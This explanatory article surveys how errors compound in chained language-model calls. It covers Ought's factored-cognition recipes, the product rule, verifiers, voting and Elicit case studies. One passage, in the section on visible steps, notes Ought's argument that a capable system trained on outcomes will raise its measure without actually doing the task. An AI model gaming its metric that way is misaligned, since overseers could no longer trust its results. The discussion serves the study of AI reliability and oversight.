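# Compounding errors in chained language-model calls: Ought's factored-cognition work and later evidence

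## How errors in chained model calls are expected to add up

A language model takes in a piece of text, called the prompt, and returns another, called the output. A call is one such request, including both the prompt and the output. Programs that use language models for elaborate tasks usually make more than one call. The first might split a question into parts, the next few might answer the parts, and the last might write a reply from those answers. A series in which later calls use the outputs of earlier ones is a chain. If an early call returns something false, the later calls build on it, and a longer chain has more places for this to happen. Compounding is the drop in the chance of a correct final answer as a chain gains fallible steps.

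Ought, a non-profit research organisation that later built the research assistant Elicit, met the problem early because its whole programme consisted of chains. The programme was called factored cognition. *Factored Cognition Primer*, Ought's tutorial (Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing, 2022), defines this as breaking a sophisticated reasoning task into many small and mostly independent tasks. A decomposition is a particular way of splitting a task, and Ought calls a program that carries one out a recipe.

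People did the work in the first of these schemes. In a May 2018 talk, Ought described a tree of "workspaces", each with a single question and a different person in charge of it for perhaps 15 minutes. That person could answer the question, take notes, or give sub-questions to other people, and saw nothing of the other workspaces except what came with the question and the sub-answers. Ought warned in the same talk that once algorithms took over some of the human actions, even a low rate of false positives "could cascade into sequences of inappropriate actions".

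### Why Ought wanted visible steps

One way to avoid the problem is to replace the chain with a single system, trained end to end until its final answers score well. Ought (2022) argued against relying on this approach. It distinguished supervising outcomes, where developers adjust a whole system according to its results, from supervising process, where they check and train the separate reasoning steps.

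Ought argued first that many important tasks, such as long-range forecasting, policy decisions and AI safety research, have no outcomes to train on, or have outcomes that arrive decades late. It also argued that any measure of outcomes is a stand-in for what people want, and that a capable enough system will find ways to raise the measure without doing the task. People already trust some things because of the process alone. Engineers had no earlier launches of the James Webb Space Telescope to go by, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan. Ought's own example was a literature review on iron supplements in which a reader can inspect every stage: clarify the question, search for papers, check whether each study is a randomised trial on similar people, discard those that fail, and summarise the rest.

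Ought conceded that "you could almost always do better through end-to-end training", at least on any one metric, and that such training soon makes the components lose their separate meanings. Compounding errors were therefore more than an engineering problem for Ought, because if chains of legible steps lose too much accuracy, developers have a good reason to replace them with systems that nobody can inspect.

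### The recursive question-answerer

The Primer's main demonstration is a program that answers questions by calling itself. Ought's chapter *Recursive amplification* gives the code, which lets the user choose a depth. At depth 0, the program sends the question directly to the model. At depth 1, it first asks the model for two to five subquestions, sends each one to the model in a separate call, and then asks the original question with the subquestions and their answers in the prompt. At depth 2, it answers each subquestion using the depth-1 procedure.

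The number of calls grows quickly. If each request for subquestions returns three, the program makes four such requests at depth 2, one for the original question and one for each of its three subquestions. It also makes 13 calls for answers: nine at the bottom, three in the middle and one at the top, for a total of 17 calls. With five subquestions per request, the number the model returned in the Primer's sample run, the total is 37. Most of the calls run in parallel, so the longest sequence in which each call waits for the previous one is only five calls.

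Whether errors compound depends on how subanswers are passed to the parent call. Ought's *One-step amplification* prints the prompt that the parent call receives. It begins "Here is relevant background information", lists the subquestions with their answers, and then tells the model to answer the main question using that background where helpful. The prompt gives no source or probability for the subanswers and doesn't mark them as another call's guesses, so a false subanswer is presented as fact. In the Primer's sample run, on whether the supplement creatine affects cognition, one subanswer described the evidence as mixed and the next said without qualification that creatine improves cognition in healthy adults. A parent call given both would have nothing in its prompt to help it choose between them.

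The final answer became more cautious as depth increased. At depth 0 the model's answer was that creatine improves cognition in people with dementia. At depth 1 it was that the effect is mixed, and at depth 2 that it is inconclusive. The added caution is probably appropriate, but Stuhlmüller and colleagues did not score the answers, so the example shows how a chain passes text along and provides little evidence of how often its answers are right.

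### The product rule

Let step accuracy, p, be the probability that a step comes out right given correct inputs. If a chain has n steps, each with accuracy p and failing independently of the others, and the final answer needs all of them to be right, then the chance of success is p^n. With 99% step accuracy, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time.

The same formula gives the length at which a chain has a 50% chance of success. Setting p^n = 0.5 and taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.5)/ln(p). Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this value of n the horizon length.

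| Step accuracy | All 17 steps right | All 100 steps right | 50% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 17% | under 0.01% | about 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 84% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | about 693 steps |

For p close to 1, the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting errors tenfold makes the horizon ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues conclude that a gain in accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, which looks negligible on a test of single steps, matters a great deal on a long task. They present the formula as an illustration, since it assumes constant accuracy and no self-correction, and in their own experiments accuracy fell as the chain went on. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, restates the rule in terms of time. If an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, its success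 rate has a half-life, and doubling the length of the task squares the agent's chance of success.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, derive a product bound that does not require the steps to be independent. If every step succeeds with probability at least p when all earlier steps are correct, the whole chain of n steps succeeds with probability at least p^n. The more questionable assumption is that one value of p holds along the whole chain and for the problem at hand.

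### Multiplying a verifier's probabilities

The product rule appears in Ought's Primer in an exercise about verifiers, which are calls that judge whether an answer or a step is correct. Ought never published it as a law about chained calls. The problem in the exercise comes from GSM8K, OpenAI's set of grade-school math word problems. OpenAI had noticed that model-written solutions "that veer off-course quickly become unrecoverable", and had trained verifiers to pick the best of 100 candidate solutions.

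In Ought's *Checking reasoning steps*, a model checks the solution to a word problem in which Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally. The solution has four steps: 8 dozen cookies, 96 cookies, 6 each, and a restatement of the answer. The model rates each step on the assumption that the previous ones are correct, giving 0.76, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.83. Multiplying these gives an estimated probability of 0.18 that all four steps are correct.

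All four steps are correct, so the 0.18 measures the verifier's doubt, not how often such a chain goes wrong. Multiplying across steps accumulates doubt just as it accumulates error.

Checking the whole answer at once went little better. The model assigned a probability of 0.07 to the answer "6" being correct when given only the answer, and 0.32 when also given the reasoning. The second figure should exceed 0.18 in any case, since an answer can be right even if one of the steps is wrong. The Primer follows these numbers with the question "how can we ever confidently conclude that an answer is correct?" and leaves it for the reader to answer.

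Part of the difficulty is arithmetic. For the scores in a four-step chain to multiply to 0.9, the verifier has to give each step about 0.974, and in a hundred-step chain about 0.999. Its score of 0.51 for 96/16 = 6 is far below both. A cruder rule that accepts any chain whose steps all score above one half happens to give the right verdict here, but the division step passes by less than a percentage point.

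The exercise also suggests regenerating the steps that look wrong. Liu and colleagues calculated how well this works when a program retries each step until it passes a check. Extra retries make the program less likely to run out of attempts, but they don't fix wrong steps that pass the check. To guarantee 95% success over 100 steps, fewer than about one accepted step in 2,000 may be wrong. Even if a check that good rejects half of all attempts, as in their hypothetical example, a 100-step task needs fewer than 200 attempts on average. Restarting the whole chain after each failure takes far more attempts because it discards correct work. At 99% accuracy per step, a 1,000-step chain would succeed about once in 23,000 complete runs.

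### Where the product rule goes wrong

If each call in the 17-call recipe is 99% accurate, the rule gives an overall accuracy of 84%. The true figure could be quite different because the recipe breaks the rule's assumptions in several ways.

Errors are concentrated in some problems more than others. If a model never errs on half of its problems and errs on 2% of steps in the other half, its average step accuracy is 99%. It completes 100 steps 57% of the time, while the product rule predicts 37%. Averaging over easy and hard problems always raises the success rate above the product rule's prediction. Ord mentioned this effect in a footnote in 2025, and it has since become the centre of a dispute. In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant failure rate after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found that success on long tasks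 falls more slowly than the product rule implies. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then proved that such curves cannot show whether the failure rate declines within individual tasks. The combined curve would look the same if every task followed the product rule exactly but some tasks were harder per minute than others. Distinguishing between these explanations requires repeated runs of the same tasks.

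A later call can also ignore a bad input or repair it. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) describes an added call by the share of wrong answers it corrects, c, and the share of right answers it corrupts, γ. If accuracy before the call was p0, accuracy afterwards is p0(1 − γ) + (1 − p0)c. The product rule is the special case in which c is zero. If both rates stayed fixed along a chain, accuracy would level off at c/(c + γ) instead of falling towards zero. With 10% correction and 1% corruption, it would settle at about 91%.

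Reitich's experiment closely resembles what happens inside the Primer's recipe. One model solved 500 arithmetic problems, and a second model then solved them with the first one's worked solutions in its prompt. When Llama 3.2 received solutions from Mistral, the weaker model, its accuracy fell from 0.838 to 0.674 because it corrected 32 wrong answers but got 114 previously right ones wrong. When Mistral received Llama's solutions, its accuracy rose from 0.346 to 0.852. Supplied text can therefore greatly improve or seriously reduce accuracy, depending on who wrote it and how well the recipient would have done alone. Breaking even gets harder as models improve. At 95% accuracy, an added call has to correct wrong answers at 19 times the rate at which it makes right ones wrong.

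Chained models also don't reliably correct errors on their own. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) traces false claims through pipelines in which each model builds on the previous one's output. Without checks, 60.7% of the claims survived to the end. A check at the end reduced this only to 58.4%, because rewriting between stages had removed the information needed to test the original claim. Checks between stages reduced it to 16.2%.

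The product rule also doesn't hold for parallel routes to the same answer, because it counts each extra route as an added risk. Two of the five creatine subquestions were nearly the same, and if either answer is enough for the parent call, a mistake in one may not matter. If two independent routes each fail 10% of the time, both fail only 1% of the time. This benefit depends on the parent call recognising which route succeeded, and the recipe gives it no help with that.

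Finally, some steps matter more than others. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) model this for tokens, the word fragments a model writes one at a time, rather than for calls. They argue that only 5% to 10% of tokens carry the long-range meaning of a text. If k of the n tokens are key, the chance of a correct text is roughly (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k), where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non, the rate on the rest, shrinks towards zero as context accumulates. Reliability then falls more slowly than the product rule predicts if k grows more slowly than n, and stops falling if k stops growing.

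The argument depends on how k grows with the length of the text. Concentrating the same errors in fewer places barely changes the chance of success. Ten steps with a 5% error rate all succeed 60% of the time, and a hundred steps with a 0.5% error rate all succeed 61% of the time. The evidence that Arbuzov and colleagues cite is mostly about the fraction of tokens that are key, about 9% in one study. If that fraction is constant, a text twice as long has twice as many key tokens, and accuracy still decays exponentially, though at a slower rate. They describe their framework as a synthesis and not a derivation, and no one has yet measured its quantities together on one benchmark. The idea applies reasonably well to chained calls, since an error in the recipe's last call does more damage than an error in one of the nine at the bottom, but the numbers do not carry over.

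### What voting can do

If errors are independent, running each step three times and keeping the majority answer makes a chain much more reliable. With p = 0.99, all three runs are right with probability 0.9703 and exactly two with probability 0.0294, so the vote is right with probability 0.9997. Over 100 steps, success rises from 37% to 97% for three times the calls. The vote has to take place at every step, because three complete chains that each succeed 37% of the time produce a correct majority only 30% of the time. If only one chain is correct, its answer is outvoted when the two wrong chains agree.

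When one model answers the same prompt three times, its errors are unlikely to be independent. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, point out that adding votes makes the result converge on the model's most common answer. Voting therefore removes occasional errors when that answer is right, but makes an error increasingly certain when it is wrong. They tested 13 open-weight models in teams of up to 30. On grade-school problems, at least one of 30 samples was right 54% of the time, compared with 34% for a single sample, but voting was barely more accurate than a single sample. Their prompts asked for the answer before any reasoning, which probably made voting less effective. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a 17.9-point gain on GSM8K from voting over sampled chains of reasoning, which they attribute to reasoning errors varying from sample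 to sample, unlike gaps in knowledge.

The calculation above no longer holds if even a small share of the errors recur across votes. If half of the 1% error rate comes from steps that the model gets wrong every time, voting by threes raises the 100-step chain's success rate from 37% to about 60%, and further votes add almost nothing.

Majority voting works better when the votes come from different models, but the gain is limited because models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. The overlap was greater among more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843 and the best single model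 scored 0.905, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

### Summing over intermediate outputs

In an ordinary chain, the program passes on one intermediate text from each call and drops the alternatives the model might have written. Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Cascades*, proposed keeping these alternatives by treating the whole composition as a probabilistic program, which they called a language model cascade, in which each call draws text at random from the model's distribution. (Engineers also use "cascade" for a different kind of system, which passes hard queries from a cheap model to an expensive one.) *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), a later paper from Ought, describes cascades alongside the Primer as related ways of composing model calls.

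The probability of an answer A to a question Q is the sum, over every possible intermediate thought T, of p(A | Q, T) × p(T | Q). Suppose a model writes one thought with probability 0.4, which leads to the answer "yes", and two others with probability 0.3 each, which both lead to "no". A chain that follows the most likely thought answers "yes", even though summing over all three thoughts gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" a probability of 0.4.

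Programs can't sum over every possible string, so they approximate the sum. According to Dohan and colleagues, the usual shortcut was to search for the single most likely thought and use only that, which still commits the program to one thought. A better approximation is to sample several thoughts together with their answers and take the most common answer. Voting over whole chains can therefore be seen as a rough estimate of the sum.

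Dohan and colleagues fit verifiers into the same scheme by attaching a verdict to each step and conditioning on every verdict being "correct". Each line of reasoning is weighted by the probability that the model would write it, times the product of its verifier probabilities. The program then rescales the weights to sum to one. This partly answers the Primer's question. A product of 0.18 is low as an absolute probability, but if the only rival solution were equally likely to be written and its verifier probabilities multiplied to 0.01, the cookie answer would end with about 95% of the weight. The result depends on how well the verifier separates good reasoning from bad, and a chain's score can shrink with length without harming its position against rivals of similar length.

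Dohan and colleagues offered this as a position paper and tested very little of it. The only method they evaluated was rejection sampling, which draws samples and discards those that fail a condition. In their one experiment, a model played Twenty Questions against itself and guessed the concept in 29% of the tasks. The sum also weights thoughts by the model's own probabilities. If most of the thoughts a model is inclined to write share the same false premise, adding them up returns the false answer with more confidence than a single chain would.

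## Early experiments with people and with GPT-3

Before language models were good enough to run its recipes, Ought tested factored cognition with people. At first it asked participants to break tasks into pieces and solve the pieces. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a switch to breaking down evaluation instead. Experts would do the work, and people who each saw a fragment of it would judge whether it was right.

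### Judging arguments one step at a time

Ought published the main result of this change in January 2020, as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% confident either that the claim was true or that it was false. The same expert then built the best case for the claim, true or not, and a second expert added rebuttals, which could only be quotations from the review.

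Each argument tree had three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with supporting quotes and rebuttals. At depth 2, subclaims linked the claim to the quotes, and judges rated each step separately. Some judges rated how likely the claim was if all its subclaims were true, and others rated how likely one subclaim was given its quotes. Judges never saw the review, and the experimenters tried to keep them from seeing more than one step of the same tree.

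At least four people rated each step. The experimenters took a chosen percentile of the ratings as the step's score, and the step passed if that score was above a threshold. Under this weakest-link rule, the method called a claim true only if every step in its tree passed. Each added step gives judges another chance to reject a sound argument, so errors still accumulate even though the rule, unlike the Primer's later exercise with a verifier, doesn't multiply probabilities.

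The analysis covered 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Their depth-2 versions had 207 steps in all, an average of 4.2 per tree. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted.

| Depth | Percentile of ratings used | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
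| 0 | 72nd | 59% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th | 69% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

These figures overstate how well the method worked. Ought chose the percentile and threshold for each depth after seeing the data, to get the highest recall with precision above 0.80. Calling every claim false would have given an accuracy of 0.51. At depth 2 the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, and rejected the other 14 true ones. Depth 2 gave 34 correct verdicts out of 49, compared with 33 out of 51 at depth 1 (the depth-1 count includes two trees that the main analysis dropped). The experimenters said their results did not show whether the two depths differ. Some depth-2 judges also saw more text than depth-1 judges did.

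Ought called the method brittle because small changes to the settings changed the results so much. With the 1st percentile and a threshold of 29%, depth-2 precision was 0.90 and accuracy 0.67. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, they were 0.60 and 0.59, and with the median and a threshold of 75%, 0.60 and 0.55. This happened because judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read. Their average rating was above 50% for most steps, including many that supported false claims, so averaging would have let more false claims through. The settings that kept false claims out relied on something close to the lowest rating any judge gave, so one unusually sceptical judge could cause a whole tree to be rejected.

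### What went wrong in the trees

To examine the errors, the experimenters used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. They counted 12 false negatives (true claims rejected) and nine false positives (false claims accepted), although a precision of 0.60 implies eight false positives.

In eight of the nine false positives, judges failed to notice that a piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that the reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement distributed worldwide despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics, its criticism of Chinese Communism, its reception, and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. None showed that the politics were the reason for the excitement, which was actually about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point out this gap because no quotation from the review stated it. Ought also listed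 overly complex steps as a cause in eight of the nine trees, although the steps were supposed to be small enough to check easily.

Half of the false negatives involved ambiguous or indirect evidence. For example, a critic can spend two paragraphs describing the scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word, and a few short quotes don't convey the same impression. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and built the trees contributed substantially to eight of the 12.

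At these settings, the method rejected half of the true claims. Under the weakest-link rule, this could happen even if each step had about an 85% chance of passing. The average tree had 4.2 steps, and if each passed independently with that probability, the whole tree would pass about half the time (0.85^4.2 ≈ 0.5). The 85% figure is an illustration, not an estimate of the judges' accuracy, because many of the rejected trees were badly built and judges were right to reject badly argued steps.

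The same assumptions give a rough estimate of how often judges missed a flaw. If a false claim's tree has one bad step and judges pass each of the other steps 85% of the time, they would have to pass the bad step about 60% of the time to produce nine false positives among 25 false claims.

Ought hoped eventually to use much larger trees, and suggested that a depth-5 tree should settle a wider range of claims than a depth-2 tree. The trees in the experiment had about 3.2 subclaims per claim. At that rate, a depth-5 tree has roughly 150 steps, and judges would have to pass 99.5% of the sound steps for half of the true claims to be accepted. Smaller steps should be easier to judge, but the experiment provides no evidence that they become that much easier.

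The experimenters also noted that Ought's own staff, who knew the purpose of the study, wrote both the claims and the arguments, that they chose claims suited to depth-2 trees, and that the instructions to judges changed slightly during the study. Wei Dai, commenting on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), found the results not very conclusive and asked whether the further experiments had ever appeared. That assessment seems fair. The study is good evidence that people can catch some bad arguments one step at a time, but it does not show whether adding depth helps or hurts.

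### GPT-3 on arithmetic

EleutherAI, an open research collective, tried factored cognition on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The group chose arithmetic because GPT-3 was bad at it, so any benefit from splitting up the work would be easy to see.

In one task, GPT-3 had to evaluate nested expressions such as ((9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1) after seeing ten solved examples in the prompt. In the direct condition, the examples gave only problems and answers. In the stepwise condition, the examples simplified each expression one operation at a time, and GPT-3 wrote out its own steps in the same way. It produced this whole chain of steps in a single call.

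A second task used separate calls to evaluate a series of functions. Each function was defined by two uses of the previous one, so evaluating the last one required evaluating many earlier ones. One kind of call listed the values needed, and another combined the returned values, much like the subquestions and final answer in Ought's recursive question-answerer.

| Depth | Nested, stepwise | Nested, direct | Branching, separate calls | Branching, direct |
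| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 66% | 15% | 22% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 39% | 4% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 17% | 2% | 0.9% | 0% |

Decomposition improved accuracy at every depth, but accuracy still fell sharply as depth increased. The improvement came from the written steps, not the extra length. When EleutherAI padded the direct prompts with spaces to give the model as much room for computation as in the stepwise condition, accuracy was slightly lower than without the padding.

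If depths 2 and 3 of the nested task had two and three times as many steps as depth 1, all equally hard, the product rule would give accuracies of 44% and 29%. Actual accuracy was lower at both depths, probably because the steps got harder. At each step GPT-3 had to copy out the rest of the expression, which is longer at greater depth, and the share of malformed outputs rose from 4.5% to 46%, mostly because of unbalanced brackets. In the branching task the work roughly doubles with each level, so the rule would square the accuracy each time, from 22% to 4.8% to 0.2%. Observed accuracy fell somewhat more slowly.

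EleutherAI reported the proportion of incorrect steps in the nested task, but its figures can't replace these guesses about how accurate a single step was. The figures, 34%, 59% and 80%, almost equal the proportions of wrong final answers. They should be lower, because one error among several steps should leave most of the steps correct.

Another problem with the branching scores is that the sample prompts EleutherAI printed do not match their own function definitions. In one, g(x) equals 2f(x + 1) + 5f(x − 3), so g(5) requires f(6) and f(2), but the solved example uses f(3) and f(7). A sample prompt for the combining step supplies f(5) = 5 but then uses the correct value, 44. If these errors are only in the write-up, they do not affect the scores. If GPT-3 received these prompts, the examples showed it how to request the wrong values and ignore the supplied ones, and the prompts caused some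 of the low accuracy.

On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice word problems, decomposition barely helped. GPT-3 scored between 21% and 22% without intermediate steps and 22.5% with them, while guessing would have scored 20%. EleutherAI suggested that the worked solutions skipped the difficult part, such as realising that a problem calls for distance = speed × time, and splitting a task doesn't help if one of the pieces is still too hard for the model.

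### Combining correct answers

A recipe can also fail even when every subquestion is answered correctly, because the model still has to combine the answers. A closely related failure is called the compositionality gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, define it with two-step tasks, such as giving the birth year of a book's author. The gap is the proportion of cases in which a model can name the author from the book and the year from the author, but can't give the year when given only the book. They credit Press and colleagues with documenting the gap in the GPT-3 family in 2022.

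The gap has shrunk with larger models, but slowly. When they got both separate steps right, the smallest Llama 3 model that Khandelwal and Pavlick tested still failed the combined task 72% of the time and the largest 39%, with no improvement between the 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate thoughts before answering, did better. OpenAI's o4-mini failed 18% of the time, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. In much smaller models, size made no difference. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), GPT-2 models trained at three sizes answered 93% to 94% of single-fact questions but 1% of two-fact questions.

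These figures should not be used directly to estimate a recipe's error, because the usual test makes a model find the intermediate fact and use it without writing it down, whereas the parent call in Ought's recipe is given the subanswers. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to Ought's. It gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, all the facts it needed for puzzles about invented families, places and numbers. The model answered every subquestion correctly in only 36 of 165 puzzles. It then got the main question wrong in 28 of those 36 according to the results for each puzzle type, or in 32 according to the paper's overall failure rate of 88.9%.

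Much of this difficulty goes away when models can write out their reasoning. In Yu and colleagues' main tests, which asked about the order and timing of real events, written reasoning cut failures to between a third and a fifth of their previous level. Newer models need less of this help. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models that had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. GPT-4 got 10% of two-fact questions and 4% of three-fact questions right, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%. No model did much better than chance with four facts. When the prompt supplied a lookup table for every step and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 got all the two-step and three-step problems right and more than 75% of the four-step problems.

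Looking up values in a table is much easier than weighing two conflicting subanswers about creatine. Still, the final call isn't necessarily a weak point for a recent model when the subanswers are clear and the rule for combining them is simple. With GPT-3-era models, a recipe's designer had to treat the final call as another step that could go wrong.

### The relay, and whether problems can be split at all

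All of these experiments used tasks that somebody already knew how to divide. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an earlier experiment that left the dividing to the participants. Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. Each person worked for ten minutes in a shared document and code editor, then handed the problem to someone who had not seen it. The participants started 40 problems and solved four.

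The longest relay involved 41 people and failed, probably because of one wrong line of code. Nobody had enough time to understand the whole program and find it. One participant recalled opening ten-page documents that took the full ten minutes to read, and made the most progress when a predecessor had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

Many problems had hardly been tried, so four out of 40 makes the relays look worse than they were. They took 48 hours in total, or 72 minutes per problem, while one person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare the relays with solo work, and Goldhaber later said that little could be concluded about factored cognition, since the choice of problems, the teams or the software could each have caused the poor result.

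Critics of factored cognition nevertheless saw the relay as confirming that intellectual work is hard to divide, as anyone who has worked in a company should expect. Each part depends on details of the others, they argue, and the people doing the work have to keep explaining things to one another. Some problems do divide well, as assembly lines show, but a general method for aligning AI would need nearly all problems to divide well, including every subproblem met on the way. A single subproblem that people can't split without losing something essential could spoil the result.

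One reply is that companies with more employees do get more done, often because different people work on different parts. The critics answer that companies are the wrong test, because factored cognition needs a group to succeed when nobody in it does a large share of the thinking, and successful companies usually have people who understand much of the whole.

A better reply is that copies of a model differ from people. Copies may have fewer conflicting interests. Human organisations also have to limit the number of coordinators and train every new employee, while a developer can work out one elaborate procedure for dividing and reporting work and use it in every call. The relay players had no such procedure and had to invent conventions as they went. Before anyone played, one defender of factored cognition had predicted that ten minutes would be far too short for the harder problems, and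 thought 30-minute turns more promising.

Defenders also point out that a tree of model calls could be vastly larger than any human organisation. Critics think this makes the problem worse. If some calls return arguments that are persuasive but wrong, and each parent passes on whatever convinces it, a larger tree will produce more of these arguments and select the most convincing ones on the way up. The product rule leaves out this selection effect because it treats every error as equally likely to survive. Ought's film-review judges mostly believed the steps they were shown, which is a small piece of evidence that the worry is realistic, though a recipe that checks claims against their sources would make it harder for persuasive errors to spread.

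## Ought's case studies in the Elicit research assistant

Ought came to think that its choice of tasks had been a weakness of its early experiments. In an August 2022 question session, it explained that when an experiment failed, its researchers often couldn't tell whether factored cognition had failed or they had picked a bad task for testing it. With Elicit, they largely no longer had to pick, because the tasks came from users. These were researchers with questions about papers, such as whether a trial was double-blind. Such questions split fairly naturally into smaller ones, like whether the participants were blinded, whether there was a placebo, and whether a given paragraph mentions one.

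At the time, Elicit answered questions about a paper in two stages. In the selection stage, a small ranking model called monoT5 scored every paragraph for relevance to the question. In the generation stage, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a model in the GPT-3 series, wrote an answer from the top paragraph alone. It was prompted to reply that the answer was not mentioned if it could not find one there. The chain is very short, but an early mistake is hard to repair because the second stage receives only that paragraph. Ought's paper *Iterated Decomposition* describes attempts to improve this method on three kinds of question.

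### Recording every call

To find out which stage had caused a wrong answer, Ought built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), an open-source Python tool that records a program as it runs. The developer marks individual functions or a whole file for recording. For each marked function, ICE records the inputs, outputs and intermediate values, including the full prompt and the model's reply, and which function called it. It can handle runs with thousands of model calls.

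The developer can then browse the run as a tree, or list all the calls to one function in a table and sort them. Clicking a call shows its details alongside the source code. Text that the program inserted into the prompt is in colour, so the developer can see that a misleading paragraph came from an earlier call and trace it back.

Ought used ICE in a loop it called iterated decomposition. A developer starts with a simple decomposition, runs it on papers for which the right answers are known, and scores the results. For each wrong answer, the developer opens the trace and looks for the step that failed. The developer may then split that step further, rewrite its prompt or give it more context. The developer reruns everything and repeats the process until the results are good enough or time or money runs out.

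### The adherence study

The most informative of the three studies was about randomised trials, in which researchers assign participants to groups called arms and give each arm a different treatment. The program had to name the experiments in a paper, name the arms in each, and describe each arm's adherence, meaning how well its participants kept to their treatment. The test set had 135 arms, but the papers gave adherence information for only 56. For the other 79, the correct answer was "not mentioned".

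Elicit's existing method got 53% of the adherence answers right (71 right, 64 wrong). Of the errors, 51 were false negatives, where the program answered "not mentioned" even though the paper gave the information. All 51 began in the selection stage, which chose a paragraph that didn't contain the answer, and the generation stage correctly reported that the answer wasn't there.

Ought tested the effect of perfect selection by using an oracle, which replaces a stage's output with the known correct output. With the right paragraphs supplied, accuracy rose to 77%, or about 33 more correct answers. Fixing all 51 errors traced to selection would have raised it to 90%. The gain was smaller because generation failed on some of the arms where selection had failed before. For example, when a paper described adherence as generally good and then gave figures, the model tended to repeat the vague statement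 and leave out the figures. Tracing each error to its first cause therefore overstates the gain from fixing that cause, because later steps can also fail on those cases once they receive correct input.

Multiplying the stage scores also doesn't predict the baseline's overall accuracy. Its selection stage had a recall of 0.09, meaning it found 9% of the relevant paragraphs. Multiplying that by the 77% accuracy of generation with perfect selection gives about 7%, but the actual accuracy was 53%. The actual figure was higher because failed selection led to the answer "not mentioned", which was correct for 79 of the 135 arms.

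A program that ignored the papers and always answered "not mentioned" would have scored 59%, better than the baseline. Ought counted each kind of error, so we can separate the arms for which the papers gave the information from those for which they didn't.

| Program | Right, of 79 arms with no information | Right, of 56 arms with information | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "not mentioned" | 79 | 0 | 59% |
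| Elicit baseline | about 73 | almost none | 53% |
| Ought's best version | 67 | 28 | 70% |

The baseline row is approximate because its error counts are inconsistent. They add up to 65, although the stated total is 64, and 59 of them are of kinds that can only occur when the paper gives the information, which was true of only 56 arms. Despite these discrepancies, the baseline almost never found an answer that was in the paper, while the best version found half of them. The rise from 53% to 70% understates this improvement. Because the baseline found so few answers, its score depended mostly on the mix of questions and would have been close to zero if every paper had reported adherence.

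### Steps that helped and steps that hurt

Ought began by replacing the ranking model. The new selection stage gave text-davinci-002 one paragraph at a time and scored it by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in the reply "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". A low score meant that the paragraph probably did contain an answer. The program passed on every paragraph whose score was low enough to meet a threshold, whereas the old method had passed on only one.

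On the adherence questions, recall rose from 0.09 to 0.76, but accuracy rose only from 53% to 61%, or about 11 more correct answers. Ought then tried several additions to this version.

| Version | Experiments | Arms | Adherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elicit baseline | 40% | 55% | 53% |
| New selection | 55% | 78% | 61% |
| New selection and pruning | 60% | 70% | 54% |
| New selection and added context | 65% | 75% | 54% |
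| New selection and worked examples for generation | 70% | 86% | 70% |

Pruning was an extra call that took all the selected paragraphs together and kept only those needed to answer the question. It helped a little in naming experiments, but lowered scores by eight points on arms and seven on adherence. The added-context step rewrote paragraphs with explanatory notes in square brackets, such as what "it" referred to. This also helped with naming experiments. Adherence paragraphs mostly made sense on their own, so the notes added more confusion than information.

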